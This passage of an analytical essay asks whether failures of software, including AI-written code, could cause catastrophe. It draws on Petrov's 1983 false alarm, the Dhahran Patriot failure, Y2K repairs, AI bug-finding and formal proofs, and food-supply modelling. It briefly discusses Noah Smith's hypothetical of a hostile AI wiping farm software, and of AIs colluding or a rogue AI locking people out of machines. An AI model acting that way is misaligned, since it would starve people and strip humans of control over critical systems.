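Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker near Moscow that received the data. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that the sun, the satellite and a missile field in Montana had lined up, so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor and the reflection looked like rocket exhaust. An official commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult light. This was a latent defect, since the software went wrong only with a particular combination of season, hour, orbit and cloud.

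Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. But the satellite picture did not show a launch, and Petrov thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles. He also knew that the system had been in service for less than a year and that false alarms happened. He reported that the alarm was false. About 23 minutes later, nothing had landed and he could relax.

Podvig thinks the computer had already sent the alarm to Petrov's superiors, probably as far up as the General Staff, though some popular accounts credit Petrov with keeping it from them. He thinks the General Staff would probably have recognized it as false anyway. Soviet plans called for retaliation only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. Before that, leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command, which let launch orders reach the missiles but did not fire any. Podvig therefore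 considers the danger somewhat exaggerated. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use in response to reliable data that missiles are on their way, but Podvig doubts the basic procedures have changed.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery had failed to track the missile because of a software fault. Iraq intended harm, but the fault was accidental and Iraq did not exploit it.

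The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second from startup and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as one third does in decimal. The computer cut the digits off to fit a 24-bit register, which made the value too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours the count was 3,600,000, and the error was 3,600,000 × 0.000000095, or about 0.34 seconds.

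The radar followed a missile by predicting where it would appear next and processing signals only from that area. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in 0.34 seconds. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) calculated how far the search area shifted.

| Hours running | Time error (seconds) | Shift (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

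After about 20 hours the radar could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

The mathematician Skeel explains in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the prediction depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times are wrong by nearly the same amount, the errors cancel when the computer subtracts one from the other. But when programmers modified the 20-year-old software to cope with fast missiles, they added a more accurate way of converting the time and used it in only some of the half-dozen or so places that needed it. The computer then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, and the full 0.34-second error remained. As at Knight Capital, a change that made sense in one part of the program caused trouble in another.

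The Army had learned of the problem two weeks earlier from Israeli data. It released a correction on 16 February, and on 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in about a minute and a half. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Engineers had repaired the fault by then, but soldiers had not been given a clear instruction for avoiding it. Even a working battery might have missed, since Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds.

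### If an AI rewrites the warning software

*The perils of "AI" to the software engineering profession* (2026) imagines a contractor who has to modernize part of an early-warning system. The old code is badly documented, so the contractor has an AI rewrite it in an afternoon. The new version passes its tests, but it mistakes a flock of geese or a falling satellite for a missile, or lacks a safeguard whose purpose nobody had written down. The essay argues that nobody can doubt the program as Petrov did, because nobody understands it.

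The fault in this story is plausible, and the one in 1983 was similar. But Petrov recognized the false alarm from the picture, what he knew about war and the system's poor record, without finding the fault in the code. His crew's checks had suggested that the software was working. The American officers compared their screens with the sensors. People can therefore recognize a false alarm without understanding the software, but they need to understand it to prevent the next one.

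The bigger danger may be software that people have learned to trust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack in any year is one in 1,000 and that the system would always report it. If the system also gives 50 false alarms a year, only about one alarm in 50,000 is real, and officers will rightly doubt each one. If better software cuts false alarms to one a century, about one alarm in 11 is real, and a president is much more likely to act on a false one. This problem applies to good software from any source, but AI-generated code could make it worse if the code is nearly always right and nobody knows when it will be wrong.

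### Sensors, officers and old code

Independent sensors can expose false warnings. In 1979 and 1980 the faults lay between the sensors and the screens, so data straight from the sensors contradicted the warnings. In 1983 the fault was in the software that interpreted the satellite's signal. Ground radar could have contradicted the warning only some minutes later, when real missiles would have risen above the horizon. The next year the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that saw the missile fields from a different angle. If one AI model wrote the software for both satellites and radars, the sensors would still be physically independent, but the programs might misread unusual signals in the same way, like the programs in the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment.

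People also stopped every one of these alarms. Podvig reports that in the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 Soviet missile command centres, and staff at all but one recognized it as a mistake. But people under time pressure also follow checklists. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber crews at any sign of attack. After June 1980, SAC changed the instructions so that under most conditions the officer had to compare the data with the sensors first.

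The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* also attributes some of the scepticism in 1979 to low tension between the superpowers. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the American alarms could have gone worse during a crisis, or if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same time. In 1980 journalists asked whether Soviet officers might respond to the American alert with one of their own, and a US defence official would not rule it out. Petrov's case is some evidence that calm is not essential to a correct judgment, since he judged the alarm correctly in 1983, a tense year.

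The idea that old, isolated systems are safe from careless changes is harder to defend. In 1979 NORAD's system was not isolated from its own tests. The Patriot's old software was modified six times in about six months, and one of those changes let the timing error through. Old systems also get replaced. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, said in a speech reported in Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* that the United States was modernizing its nuclear command and communications and integrating AI.

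### AI in the armed forces

There appears to be no public information on how much military software AI models have written, or on whether any of it runs in nuclear warning systems. In December 2025 the Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, a platform of AI tools for its staff, as Erin Dumbacher noted in Foreign Affairs. People can use general-purpose tools like these to write programs as well as memos. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also has a programme to translate old code automatically from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Testers can check the new program against the old one, as they can with COBOL in banking.

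Nuclear forces seem to be adopting AI more slowly than the rest of the military. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp wrote in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear uses were a lower priority, although work continued on areas such as cybersecurity for nuclear command. The Pentagon was concentrating on planning, intelligence, operations and office work. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026) adds that military command increasingly depends on computing and telecommunications owned by civilian companies. AI-generated code from ordinary suppliers could therefore enter defence systems even if the armed forces write none themselves.

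The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes a different use of AI, helping to predict that an enemy is about to launch. The danger here comes from an AI's judgement rather than from code it wrote, so it is marginal to the claim. But this use removes the protection that worked in 1979 and 1980, because the absence of missiles on radar does not contradict a prediction that they are about to be launched.

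Official policy focuses on the final decision. The 2022 US defence strategy requires a human "in the loop" for any decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use them. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022, but Russia had not joined them.

Governments may be tempted to give up that control. Schwartz and Horowitz asked more than 100 British members of parliament and 1,000 citizens to imagine that Russia had threatened NATO with a nuclear strike. When told that an automated system would carry out the threat, citizens were 13 percent more likely to believe it, and politicians were 9 percent more likely to favour backing down. Governments could therefore gain from automating a threat or pretending to have done so.

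Human control is also a limited safeguard against bad data. People were in control in 1979, 1980 and 1983, when their screens showed attacks that were not happening. A president who ordered a launch because of a false warning would comply with the policy, whether a person or an AI had written the warning software. Requiring confirmation from sensors with separately written software would address this more directly, although it would take some of the few minutes available for a decision.

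### What a mistaken launch could cost

The false alarms killed nobody, and the Patriot failure was one of many events in a war. In 2019 researchers at Princeton simulated a nuclear war between the United States and Russia and estimated 57 million injuries and 34 million deaths within a few hours, with the deaths more than three times the usual threshold for a global catastrophe. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in Nature Food that more than five billion people could starve after such a war, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Other researchers dispute how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, but the deaths from the explosions alone would satisfy condition 6.

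The uncertain step is from a false alarm to a launch. If software faults had a one in 100,000 chance of causing a full nuclear war each year, they would cause an average of about 340 deaths a year on the Princeton figure and 50,000 on Xia's. Nobody knows the real chance, and the lack of a mistaken launch so far does not narrow it much. Even if the chance of a mistaken launch had been one in 100 every year since 1979, the world would have had about a 62 percent chance of reaching 2026 without one.

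## The Year 2000 problem and who can repair failed software

Organizations had several years to prepare for the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, whereas officers have only minutes to respond to a false missile warning. Programmers had stored years as two digits, and much of their software would go wrong when 99 became 00. Organizations repaired their most important systems in time, and little of consequence happened on 1 January 2000. Y2K is the closest thing to a worldwide test of condition 5, although people still disagree about what it proved.

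### Two digits for the year

Thomas, a software engineer who led the consultancy Deloitte's international Y2K work, explains the fault in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). A program that stores 1935 as 35 can work out a person's age in 1999 by subtracting 35 from 99, which gives 64. In 2000 it subtracts 35 from 0 and gets −35. In 1999, a bank card that expires in 00 appears to have expired 99 years ago. In an early case in 1992, 104-year-old Mary Bandar of Winona, Minnesota, was invited to join an infant class because her birth year was recorded as 88.

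Storing years as two digits made sense in the 1960s, when storage was expensive and much data sat on punched cards with 80 columns. Later programmers kept the format partly so that new programs could read old data, and few expected their work to last until 2000. Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in 1998 that he had written such programs himself. He said they were so poorly documented that he would have a terribly hard time following them now. Thousands of programmers had made the same choice for the same reasons, which produced a common-mode fault even though the software had no common supplier.

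Some date faults caused failures early, which gave everyone else a warning. Programs that looked ahead met the Year 2000 fault before midnight on 31 December 1999. Some British card machines checked four working days ahead and began rejecting cards in the last days of that month. A different date fault had shut down an aluminium plant on 31 December 1996, because its control program could not handle the 366th day of a leap year. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard about the failure and overrode the program by hand.

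### The repair

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts American spending at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. Worldwide estimates run from about $300 billion to $500 billion, though Thomas calls the evidence for them weak.

Companies first had to list every system they owned, and many had never done so. They could then expand each year to four digits, which also meant converting stored data and every program that shared it. A cheaper method, called windowing, left the data unchanged and changed the programs to infer the century from the two-digit year. For example, a program might read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Other companies replaced their old systems or, especially outside the United States, set their computers' clocks back.

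Year 2000 repairs became much cheaper as the work went on. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations and the World Bank set up to coordinate countries' efforts, repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, and experts expected them to cost more than $4 by 1998. But automated tools cut the cost to a few cents. At three cents a line, repairing a program of 500,000 lines would cost $15,000, compared with at least $500,000 at 1996 prices.

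Those tools searched for a known kind of fault, so nobody needed to understand the whole program. That was important because comprehension debt was already large. Thomas once asked 60 IT directors from a single large British group whether they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors, and none was confident. Programmers had kept corrected versions in their own folders and left without writing anything down.

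Engineers could also rehearse the failure by moving a clock forward. When a Swedish nuclear operator did this in 1998, the reactor's computers could not recognize the date, so they shut the reactor down. Chrysler tried it at a car plant in 1997, and the security system would not let anyone in or out.

### What still failed

The Senate committee lists hundreds of faults from January 2000 and judges that none caused serious disruption. Several US airports briefly lost wind-shear alerts, some Medicare payments arrived a day late, and 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. Thomas mentions 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns, but the committee's list does not support this. It records mostly minor faults in monitoring equipment, plus a 45 percent cut in output at a Ukrainian plant.

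Some Y2K repairs caused failures themselves. A faulty fix stopped the Pentagon from processing satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, and for several days afterwards the Pentagon received very little data from five satellites. In Manatee County, Florida, changes meant to prevent Y2K faults delayed 20,000 customers' utility bills by a month.

The worst known harm to patients came from a program that kept running but gave wrong results. At the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, software that assessed the risk of Down's syndrome in pregnancy began miscalculating the women's ages. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports that 150 women received incorrect results and that the error went undetected for four months. Four women gave birth to babies with the syndrome and two others had late abortions. Thomas says the error was discovered only when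 a health visitor noticed an unusual number of affected babies. AI-written code with hidden errors could cause similar harm, and nobody can start repairing it until someone notices the problem.

The full list of failures must be longer, since companies had no reason to publicize faults they had already fixed. The committee found that 32 countries officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there. Its chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, said in Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* that many people abroad were embarrassed about their problems and kept quiet. But a country could not have hidden a long power cut or a collapse of its banks.

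### Did the repair prevent a disaster?

The economist John Quiggin thinks most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted (*The Y2K scare*, 2005). He notes that Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, that much of Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem, and that many small firms and schools made few preparations. All of them came through with few problems, although countries with old, neglected code should have suffered most. Quiggin would have repaired the few systems that could not be allowed to stop and used "fix on failure" for the rest, correcting faults only after they appeared.

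He blames the overspending on incentives. Managers who argued for waiting faced blame, and perhaps a lawsuit, if something broke, while those who repaired everything risked very little because a quiet New Year would look like proof of success.

The Senate committee concluded that the spending was justified, though it was somewhat surprised that other countries fared so well. It suggested that late starters used tools and lessons that others had paid for, that multinational companies repaired the systems at their foreign branches, and that many infrastructure operators switched to manual control or kept extra staff on duty that night. Quiggin finds the argument about borrowed lessons unconvincing. He says that if the danger lay in vast numbers of individual devices, somebody still had to check each one, and if late starters could rely on others' work, Australia should have waited and done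 the same.

Italy's spending on repairs weakens it as an example of an unrepaired country, however. Thomas quotes Cooperation Center figures that put Italy's 1999 spending at about $97 per telephone line, against $195 in the United States. Telephone lines are a rough measure of how computerized a country is, so Italy spent about half as much as the United States for its level of computerization.

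Quiggin's case is stronger on embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and factory machines. In late 1998 and early 1999 experts expected 2 to 3 percent of them to fail, but by the end of 1999 tests suggested 0.001 percent. With about 7 billion such devices in the world, the expected number of failures fell from at least 140 million to about 70,000. Fears of widespread blackouts had been based largely on the expected failure of these chips.

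The case for repairing bank and payroll software is much stronger, since these programs used dates constantly and many failed in testing. Quiggin's own plan would have covered the most critical of them. The repairs probably prevented serious economic damage, though much of the other spending achieved little.

Either account makes condition 5 look harder to meet. If the repair averted a disaster, then governments and companies can organize a huge repair, but they need advance warning. If the danger was mostly exaggerated, then ordinary engineers can fix most faults as they appear, but only if someone can diagnose those faults quickly.

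### What a sudden failure would lack

| What helped with Y2K | A sudden failure of AI-written software |
|---|---|
| A known date | The defect could strike at any time |
| A known fault that tools could search for | Engineers would first have to find the fault |
| About four years of work | Hours or days before stocks run down |
| Programmers who could read the code, some of them called out of retirement | Possibly nobody who had ever read it |
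| Working power, telephones and internet | Any of these might have failed too |

*Y2K 2.0* (Dash, 2026) compares the security flaws that AI now finds to the Year 2000 problem, except that this time nobody knows which systems are faulty or "what date the new millennium starts". Dash is writing about attackers, but nobody would know where or when accidental failures would occur either.

Not knowing the fault probably hinders repair more than not understanding the code. The case of the 60 IT directors shows that organizations could repair code they barely understood once they knew what to look for. The way software fails can also make the cause easier to find. CrowdStrike's engineers identified the bad file within hours because the computers crashed immediately, whereas the race condition in Ohio took eight weeks to find.

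Some future faults have a known date. Many older computers count time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, in a format whose largest value is 2,147,483,647. The count will reach that limit on 19 January 2038. *Code is a liability (not an asset)* (Doctorow, 2026) uses this fault and Y2K to argue that software wears out even if nobody touches it, because the world around it changes. On this view, an AI that writes far more code also creates far more upkeep. But the 2038 fault is known in advance, and AI tools should make it cheaper to repair than Y2K was.

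### Could AI do the repair?

The best reply to the argument from condition 5 is that repairing software no longer requires a person who knows the code. An AI model can read a million lines in far less time than the weeks GE's team needed, and can work on many possible causes at once.

In 2026, hobbyists used AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs. A finished program is made of machine instructions that people can hardly read, and teams of volunteers used to spend years turning one game back into source code. AI changed this work so quickly that the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced in October that it was closing, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026). A utility that had lost its software's source code, or had never understood it, could perhaps recover a readable version in the same way.

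This method suits games because a computer can check the result against the original, as TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains. That check can't show whether a broken payments program has been repaired, because a faithful copy keeps the old faults, as with translated COBOL. The recovered code gives engineers something to study, but they still need another way to tell whether a correction works.

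AI is also good at finding faults in unfamiliar code. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations a powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search their software for security flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports 2,100 flaws patched in three weeks with Claude Security, a related tool that also proposes corrections. These flaws matter mainly because attackers can exploit them, but finding and correcting other kinds of mistakes in unfamiliar code takes much the same skill.

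Corrections come more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find there. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reviewed the ledger in November, when Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings and had listed 7,349 of them publicly. Of those listed, 217 were marked fixed and another 4,866 had gone to the maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Most of the rest were duplicates or withdrawn. Between early September and early November, the total grew by almost 12,000 findings, while the number marked fixed rose by 15.

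The count of 217 understates the repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the review against Anthropic's dashboard, which shows 629 flaws that maintainers have corrected, whether or not they replied to the report. That is about 12 percent of the 5,087 reports sent, rather than about 4 percent, but it still leaves most of the reported flaws open. VulnCheck sells data on security flaws, so it has some interest in an unflattering result.

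People cause most of the delay. Anthropic said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", and some maintainers, who had reason to be cautious, asked it to slow down. By November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer program curl, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports and found that 19 of those 25 described no vulnerability.

An emergency repair would go faster than this. Volunteers can leave a minor flaw for months, but an electricity company whose screens had gone dark would put every engineer on the problem without waiting for a report. Still, someone would have to decide whether to trust the AI's correction. Staff at Knight Capital made their losses worse with a hasty fix, and exhausted engineers would struggle to choose among 20 plausible corrections from an AI if most were wrong.

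Restricted access to AI models could also hinder repairs. AI companies limit the use of their strongest models because the skills that help repair software also help attackers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) describes a programme in which approved security professionals can use Anthropic's models with fewer restrictions. If a water company had never applied, the model might refuse to reverse-engineer its control software.

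### Proof that a program is correct

Engineers could trust an AI's correction more easily if a computer could check a proof that it is right. They write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program always meets the specification, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies every step. This way, engineers don't have to read the program or trust whoever wrote the proof.

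Leap years show the advantage of proof over testing. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. A program that checks only for divisibility by 4 gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099, including 2000, so testing all 199 of those years would find no error. It gives the wrong answer for 2100. A proof has to cover every year, so an attempt to prove the program correct would fail on 2100 and expose the mistake now.

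This method used to take a great deal of work. The best-known example is seL4, the core of a small operating system, which a team in Australia proved correct in 2009. Its roughly 9,000 lines of code required about 200,000 lines of proof and about 20 person-years of work. AI was little help at first. *VERINA*, a 2025 test by Ye and colleagues, contains 189 programming tasks in Lean, and the best model produced a valid proof in a single attempt on fewer than one in 20 of them.

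AI became much better at proofs in 2026. OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by one model in October, and about 45 percent came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The claim that a program meets its specification is also a theorem, and people check its proof with the same tools. If proofs about programs become as easy to produce, they could remove much of the delay in Anthropic's ledger, because a maintainer could use the checker to verify a correction.

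A proof that a program meets its specification does not show that the specification is right. If a 1970 specification had said that a two-digit year always means a year in the 1900s, a programmer could have proved that a payroll program met it, and the program would still have failed in 2000. For code that nobody has read, people would need to understand the specification instead. This is usually a smaller job, but it gets harder if an AI writes the specification too.

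A proof about one program also does not cover the other programs it works with. After a windowing repair, one company's program might read 25 as 1925 while its supplier's reads it as 2025. Both programs could meet their own specifications, and an invoice sent from one to the other would still be misdated by a century. Fonseca and colleagues found this kind of weakness in 2017 when they examined three systems with proofs of correctness. Most of the 16 bugs they found arose where proven code relied on false assumptions about the unproven code it interacted with.

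Specifications often omit speed as well. Microsoft's gateway fix could have met a specification that required the right answer to every request and still have locked up under load. Engineers can include timing in a proof, but that is harder, and the result depends on the exact machine.

Proofs are therefore more useful against condition 3 than against condition 5. An organization that already has a good specification could check an emergency repair within hours, while one that has only code that no one has read would first have to work out, during the failure, what the code was supposed to do.

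### When the repair tools fail too

The Cooperation Center considered electronic networks one of the main assets of the Y2K repair because they let people in different countries exchange solutions within minutes. Advanced AI models usually run in distant data centres, so repairs that use them depend even more on networks. To use one of these models, an engineer needs power for a computer, a working connection and an AI company whose own systems are running.

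Facebook had a smaller version of this in October 2021. A faulty maintenance command cut its data centres off from the internet for about six hours and disabled many of the internal tools its engineers would have used to investigate. They had to travel to the data centres, where strict security slowed them down.

A regional blackout would not stop AI repair, because a model on another continent would keep running and a control room could reach it through a single satellite link. The danger is greatest if the fault is worldwide and reaches the AI companies or the cloud services they use. These companies already have AI write most of their new code, so the AI doing the repairs may depend on the same kind of software as the systems it repairs. Even if the AI services survived, thousands of organizations might need them in the same hour.

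Organizations can reduce this dependence. Some capable models are free to download, and a utility could keep one on its own computers, along with its software's source code and specifications, and power them with its own generator. Such a model would be weaker than the best commercial ones, but it would work without an internet connection. Staff would also need to practice making repairs with it. The Cooperation Center concluded from Y2K that organizations have to test their emergency plans as well as write them. A utility could test its plan by planting a fault in a spare copy of its system, disconnecting the internet and timing the repair.

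## Whether a lasting loss of software could starve or end a civilization

In the failures described so far, people restored the service within hours, days or, at TSB, months. Condition 6 requires a longer failure in a service people cannot live without. Food is the obvious candidate. The economics writer Noah Smith describes the food supply failing in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), a post on his blog Noahpinion.

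### Two versions of Smith's scenario

In 2023 Smith argued that language models could not destroy humanity because they could only talk to people. Vibe coding later led him to add starvation to his list of ways AI could do so. He writes that more or less every tractor, harvester and food-processing machine in rich countries runs on software, and he expects AI to write all that software fairly soon. He compares the result to E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which a vast machine looks after people in their separate rooms until it fails and most of them die.

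In the version he describes at greatest length, a hostile AI sends out malicious updates or wipes the software. The machines stop, people everywhere begin to starve within weeks, and civilization collapses soon afterwards. This version is outside the claim because the AI intends the harm.

Smith describes the other version in a few sentences. Ten years from now, the software "just stops working for some reason", and too few people can still program well enough to restart it. His evidence for the loss of skill is Anthropic's trial with 52 developers, which tested beginners on one small library, and a writer's account of how vibe coding was making him mentally lazier. He also cites the supply chains that companies had trimmed for efficiency, which broke in the 2020 pandemic. But he doesn't explain what would stop every machine at once. A hostile AI could coordinate the failure, but an accident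 would require the same defect in machines from many makers and something to trigger it everywhere.

Smith ranks this scenario well below his main fear, which is that terrorists will use AI to design viruses. He argues that no AI company has a monopoly, so if the AI behind the tractors failed, people could probably use another one to fix the code. He allows that this might not work if the AIs colluded or a rogue AI locked people out of the machines. Both exceptions require a hostile AI, so his argument is stronger for accidents than for attacks. It also depends on the second AI still having power and a network when the tractors have stopped.

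One of Noahpinion's readers doubted that the skill would disappear, arguing that schools still teach arithmetic although everyone has a calculator, and that people who lost their calculators could quickly relearn it. Repairing a tractor's engine controls is harder to relearn than long division, and it may require the manufacturer's documents and passwords. But a country would need only a few thousand people who could do it. Another reader dismissed the idea that vibe coding had reached the software inside machines. There appears to be no public data that would settle that.

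### How long the food would last

The world holds more food than Smith's "few weeks" suggests. Global reserves typically last four to seven months, according to *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023). Harvests are also spread over the year. Most wheat in the Northern Hemisphere is harvested between June and August, and most in the Southern Hemisphere around the turn of the year. If a fault stopped every harvester in the world for a month and farmers lost a tenth of the year's food as a result, the loss would equal 1.2 months' supply, which the reserves could cover if countries shared them.

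Food reserves would last longer than farmers could wait for a repair. Ripe wheat may start to spoil after only two or three weeks in the field, so a repair that took two months would come too late for wheat that was ripe when the software failed. Unmilked cows begin to suffer within a day.

Farms vary widely in how well they can work without software. In May 2024 a solar storm disrupted the satellite signals that guide tractors across the American Midwest at planting time. Some farmers stopped for hours or days, and others steered by hand, which worked because only the guidance had failed. If the software that controls the engine fails, the tractor stops, and the farmer needs an older one that runs without software. Many older tractors exist, and in 2020 the Minneapolis Star Tribune reported that 40-year-old models were selling for high prices at auction, partly because their owners can repair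 them without a dealer's computer.

Condition 3 is easier to meet on large farms, where a few manufacturers dominate. By common estimates, John Deere sells more than half of the large tractors and combine harvesters in the United States. Manufacturers can also access machines remotely. In 2022 a Ukrainian dealer locked harvesters that Russian troops had stolen and driven hundreds of miles away. A faulty update could reach machines the same way, although releasing it in stages would limit how many it affected, as it would have with CrowdStrike's faulty update.

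Farming could, in principle, survive a permanent loss of its software without going back to horses. In 1970 the world fed about 3.7 billion people using fertilizer and tractors and trucks that contained almost no software. Factories could build such machines again if they had power, steel and time. The danger is that this would take years, while today's machines can't run without their code and more than twice as many people need to eat.

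### Harvests without electricity or industry

Moersdorf and colleagues modelled a sudden worldwide loss of electricity that shuts down most industry, a broader scenario than the failure of farm machines. They estimated how much wheat, corn, rice and soybeans farmers could still grow. Those four crops supply 57 percent of the calories people eat.

The researchers divided the world's farmland into cells about nine kilometres across and fitted a statistical model relating each cell's yield to its fertilizer, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. Then they replaced the farming inputs with what farmers would have after the disaster. In the first year of this scenario, electric irrigation pumps stop and farmers have only about a tenth of the usual fertilizer and pesticide, taken from surplus stocks. Machinery keeps running, because the diesel above ground would cover about 16 months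 of farming's normal fuel use. People slaughter most livestock for food and keep the cattle that can pull a plough. From the second year, fuel, fertilizer and pesticides are gone.

Wheat yields fall by 37 percent in the first year, rice by 32 percent, corn by 30 percent and soybeans by 15 percent. Later, the losses reach 48 percent for wheat and corn, 42 percent for soybeans and 35 percent for rice. Yields fall most in the regions that farm with the most machinery and chemicals.

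| Region | Loss in the first year | Loss once stocks are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | About 26% | About 26% |
| Asia | About 32% | About 32% |
| Europe and South America | About 25% | 44% |
| North America and Oceania | About 30% | 48% |

The figures for Africa and Asia are averages over both periods, whose figures differed little. Losses are much more uneven within regions, and parts of Central Europe could lose up to 75 percent.

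The real losses would probably be larger, because the model leaves out seed supply and whether farmers know how to work without machines. Much of the world's corn grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy every year from large companies. Earlier research had put the fall at about 60 percent. Some of the model's results are odd, such as higher rice yields without pesticides, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the regional pattern.

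The method may also overestimate harvests in Smith's scenario, because it estimates what a mechanized farm would grow without machines by looking at places that already manage without them and have animals, hand tools and enough workers. Suppose a wheat farm of 1,000 hectares loses its harvesters. A practised worker with a scythe can cut about 0.4 hectares a day, so clearing the farm in 20 days would take 125 of them, plus others to bind, cart and thresh. Ploughing it would take 200 cattle at the model's rate of five hectares each. Few such farms have the workers, tools or cattle, and some might harvest almost nothing in their first season without machines. In the model, a year of remaining diesel gives people time to make tools and train. In Smith's scenario the machines stop on the first day, but power, fuel and fertilizer plants may survive.

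None of this shows that software could cause such a loss. Moersdorf and colleagues list four possible causes: nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, solar storms, coordinated cyberattacks, and a pandemic so deadly that essential workers stay at home. The first two destroy equipment such as large transformers. The list does not include accidental software failure, which would have to shut down most of the world's separate grids and keep them down for more than a year. By comparison, the 2003 blackout affected part of one grid for a few days.

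*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines the opposite case, in which all farming stops but factories, power and transport are undamaged. It calls this an instructive worst case, not a realistic event. It suggests that the United States has enough food in reserve to allow time to produce alternative foods, and industry varied enough to keep most of its factories running without trade. A failure confined to farm software would resemble this case more than Moersdorf's, because industry could still build replacements.

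### Growing food and moving it

Even if harvests fell by 45 percent, 45 percent of people would not necessarily starve. Emily Cassidy and colleagues estimated in 2013 that people directly eat about 55 percent of the world's crop calories. Animals eat 36 percent, and the remaining 9 percent goes to fuel and other industrial uses. If harvests fell by that much and people ate everything that was left, they would have about as many crop calories as they eat directly now, but they would lose most of their meat, milk and eggs.

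That calculation assumes that the food reaches them. Much of the surviving grain would be outside the countries that needed it, and some would be animal feed that people had to clean, mill and deliver. Without electricity, fuel or telephones, processing and moving the grain would be harder than growing it.

Failures of distribution alone can probably kill millions of people. In 1943, between two and three million people died of famine and disease in Bengal. The economist Amartya Sen calculated that the province had more food that year than in 1941, when there was no famine, and argued that rural labourers died because food prices had risen beyond their wages. Some historians dispute his figures, but few doubt that prices and official decisions made the famine much worse.

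Software now handles much of food distribution. Alzuhair (2026), in *Replacing Humans With Machines Is Leaving Truckloads of Food To Rot*, argues that a shipment that digital systems can't verify cannot legally be released, insured or sold. He describes a hypothetical failure as a stress test, not a prediction. In it, trucks are loaded but their release codes fail, and within days the records no longer match what is on the shelves. After about 72 hours people have to take over by hand, but companies have often dropped their paper procedures and stopped training staff to use them.

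His main example is the 2021 ransomware attack on JBS, one of the world's largest meat companies. Its plants stopped even though the animals, workers and buildings were still there. Some Australian farmers managed to override the systems, and most of the company's plants were working again within days. An accidental software failure would have tested the same fallback.

Many of the obstacles Alzuhair describes are rules that a government facing hunger could suspend. Drivers could carry food without release codes, and shops could write down what they received. Suspending rules would not replace the robots in a warehouse that relies on them to store and fetch every pallet. A country could judge its exposure better from how much food it keeps in such warehouses, and how fast people could empty them by hand, than from the age of its tractors.

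### Which places would cope

Countries would suffer to very different degrees, which is a strong reason to doubt a worldwide collapse. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 152 documents on which places would best withstand global catastrophes. It finds that the simplest protection against a loss of infrastructure is low reliance on digital technology and complex supply chains. Smallholder farmers who use little fertilizer would keep growing about as much as they do now. Older electricity grids that people can run by hand also help.

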